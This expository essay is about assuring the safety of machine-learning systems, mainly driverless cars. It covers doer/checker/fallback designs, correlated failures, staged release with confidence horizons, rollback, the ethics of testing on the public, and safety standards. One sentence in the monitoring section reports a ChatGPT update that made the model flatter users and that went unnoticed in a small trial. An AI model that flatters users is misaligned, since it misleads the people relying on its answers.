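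The proposal is most useful where engineers can prove that the common cases are safe and sample only from the rest, as they can for ordinary programs. Such a proof is difficult to get for a network that drives a car.

### A checker with a safe fallback

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and try to catch its errors. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design for driverless cars called Doer/Checker/Fallback. The doer, usually a neural network, plans a path. The checker assesses the path and, if it looks unsafe, switches control to a fallback that takes a simple, low-risk action, such as stopping at the roadside.

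Suppose the doer makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 uses, and the checker misses a danger equally often. If these failures are independent, they coincide with probability 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8, or once in 100 million uses. Now suppose that a tenth of the doer's failures have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as fog that blinds the camera they share. The probability that both fail is then

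0.1 × 10^-4 = 10^-5

plus a negligible amount from coincidences. The pair fails once in 100,000 uses, a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggested. For the shared causes to add no more than 10^-8, they could account for only one in 10,000 of the doer's failures.

Two networks can easily share such causes. They may have learned from the same pictures, with the same labelling mistakes and missing situations. A checker that uses a different sensor and method, such as a radar with a simple distance rule, probably shares fewer failures with the doer.

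### Why nobody can demonstrate independence

Butler and Finelli examined whether duplication could show that software meets extreme reliability targets that testing cannot confirm. They considered three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. At one run per second, the failure probability is about 10^-8 per hour. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere between 0 and about 10^-2 per hour.

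To justify the smaller number, an engineer has to show that joint failures are extremely rare. But the system fails whenever two programs fail together, so measuring the rate of joint failures takes about as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, joint failures would occur at a rate of around 10^-10 per hour. If the true rate were 10^-7 per hour, the engineer would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in 100 years of testing, and might take that as evidence of independence.

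Experiments can show that less reliable programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Finding independence at this level of reliability would be weak evidence of independence in much more reliable programs, whose few remaining faults may be of a different kind.

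Checkers are still useful despite this argument. About 300,000 uses of the pair without a failure would support a claim that it fails at most once in 100,000 uses, with no assumption about independence. The claim of one failure in 100 million uses does depend on that assumption.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) adds that a safety monitor does not make it easier to demonstrate safety statistically. The monitor's effectiveness depends on the vehicle it monitors, so engineers cannot assume that its effectiveness on one vehicle will hold for another. For example, a monitor may catch 99% of an early network's errors because most are obvious, but miss the errors of a better network, which may make only subtle ones.

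After mid-air collisions above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, US law required large aircraft to carry a separate layer of protection called TCAS, which warns pilots independently of air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulations suggest TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft has it. This is a large benefit, but much smaller than the factor of 10,000 in the independent example. TCAS also raises many unnecessary alarms in crowded airspace. False alarms are a problem for a checker in a car too, because stopping suddenly for no reason can cause a crash.

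### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

Even a careful safety argument may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. Strigini (2025) showed in a talk how much a little doubt matters. Suppose engineers have "proved" a failure probability of 10^-7 per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong and the true figure is 10^-2. The overall probability is then

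0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3

Almost all of the remaining failure risk comes from doubt about the first argument. A second argument that guarantees a risk of at most 10^-4 even if the first one fails would reduce the total to about 10^-5. Safe operation under close monitoring also reduces the doubt, which is the reason for releasing a system in stages.

Bishop and colleagues quantify this practice in their 2022 paper. They ask how much farther a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted level, rather than whether a car's accident rate is below some tiny value. They call this distance the confidence horizon, and each accident-free mile extends it.

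A simple calculation, in the spirit of conservative Bayesian inference, shows how stages without an accident reduce the risk in the next one. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a type of car will practically never cause an accident and assumes the worst about the other 10%. The risk of an accident in the first stage could be as high as 10%. After one stage without an accident, the risk in a second stage of the same length is at most 2.6%. After ten such stages, the risk in the next is at most about 0.4%. The risk falls because a car with a high accident rate would probably have had an accident by then, and a car with a low rate will probably not have one in the next stage. If the accepted risk is 1% per stage, each new stage can add almost 30% to the miles already driven.

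As a fleet grows, it takes less time to drive the miles that its record supports. If the record supports another 10 million miles, 200 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year can operate for a year, but 400 can operate for only six months. Bishop and colleagues show how to choose a growth rate that keeps the risk within the limit.

As with any trial without failures, the record loses much of its value when the company installs a new release or moves to a city with different conditions.

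### Monitoring and rollback

Staging limits how many failures follow the first one, though it does not change the chance that a fault will eventually cause a first failure. Suppose a new release fails once in 100,000 uses, the developer notices the fault after ten failures, and restoring the old release takes three days. With 10 million uses a day, the ten failures happen within two and a half hours, and another 300 follow before the old release is back. If only 1% of uses go to the new release, the ten failures take ten days, but only three more follow.

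Staged release limits harm only if somebody notices the failures. Before releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI tried it on a small group, but the group's ratings did not reveal the problem. A small stage may also include none of the situations that cause a failure, such as a self-driving car meeting a stopped school bus. Rolling back a release cannot undo a death or a successful cyberattack, so a system that could cause great harm in a single use needs strong evidence of safety before even the first stage.

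### Testing on the public

Critics object that staged release makes the public the test subjects. Patients in a clinical trial normally give their consent, and an ethics committee reviews the plan, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi has not been asked for consent.

The usual defence of staged release is that it is unavoidable. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) summarises Bishop and colleagues as arguing that staged growth is inevitable because safety claims made beforehand have a real chance of being wrong. Like a staged release, a full release would test the system on the public, but it would expose more people and leave less chance to stop in time.

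This is a good argument for staged release over full release, but it does not show that a system is ready for its first stage. The calculation above required 90% confidence before the first mile, and the people exposed to the remaining 10% doubt had not agreed to it. Keeping a system off the road also causes harm if the system would have prevented crashes, but the developer is a poor judge of that trade-off because it gains from the release. The objection is therefore strongest against companies that set their own limits and keep the results private. An independent party could approve the accepted risk in advance, require the company to publish its failures, and set the conditions under which it must stop.

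### How the standards treat unknown hazards

Three documents guide this work for road vehicles. The first, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or in performance. For example, a network might fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume while working exactly as its developers built it.

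The standard requires developers to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones, according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the industry standards body ASAM. Meeting the second requirement takes evidence about how often driving still reveals new hazards, which a list of scenarios cannot provide. For example, if a million representative miles reveal no new hazard, the rule of three puts the rate of new hazards below three per million miles, provided that somebody would have recognised one.

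ISO's published table of contents includes separate clauses on the residual risk from unknown scenarios, the recommendation for release, and monitoring the vehicle in operation.

The American standard UL 4600 covers the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough. Bishop and colleagues note that developers must keep updating this argument with evidence from actual operation. A surprise on the road therefore counts against the original argument and may require a new one. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448 and an older standard on malfunctions to AI components. Salako and Muhammad describe it as guidance for building convincing safety claims about those components.

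### Who accepts the remaining risk

ISO 21448 has a clause on specifying acceptance criteria for the residual risk, but none of the three documents sets a number that every vehicle must meet. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) explains that developers usually take an average rate of deaths or crashes from existing records as the acceptance criterion. They then calculate the validation target, which is the number of hours or miles of testing needed to show that the vehicle meets that criterion. With the American fatality rate of 2013, this calculation gives the 275 million miles in the RAND report.

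The manufacturer usually chooses the criterion and makes the case for release. Regulators may grant permits, set limits or intervene later, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

Regulators in other industries have handled the same gap between targets and evidence in different ways. US and European aviation rules still ask for a catastrophic failure probability of at most 10^-9 per flight hour. But Bishop and colleagues explain that the regulators do not require a statistical demonstration for design faults, including those in software. They accept evidence that the developers followed strict engineering practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good engineering and for independent checks that include statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing because each safety system in a nuclear plant usually has a more modest target and other systems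 to back it up.

An average criterion also does not determine who bears the risk. A fleet could meet a target for total crashes while repeatedly endangering children at school buses. He and colleagues suggest a threshold for driverless cars that only half of the respondents in a survey found acceptable.
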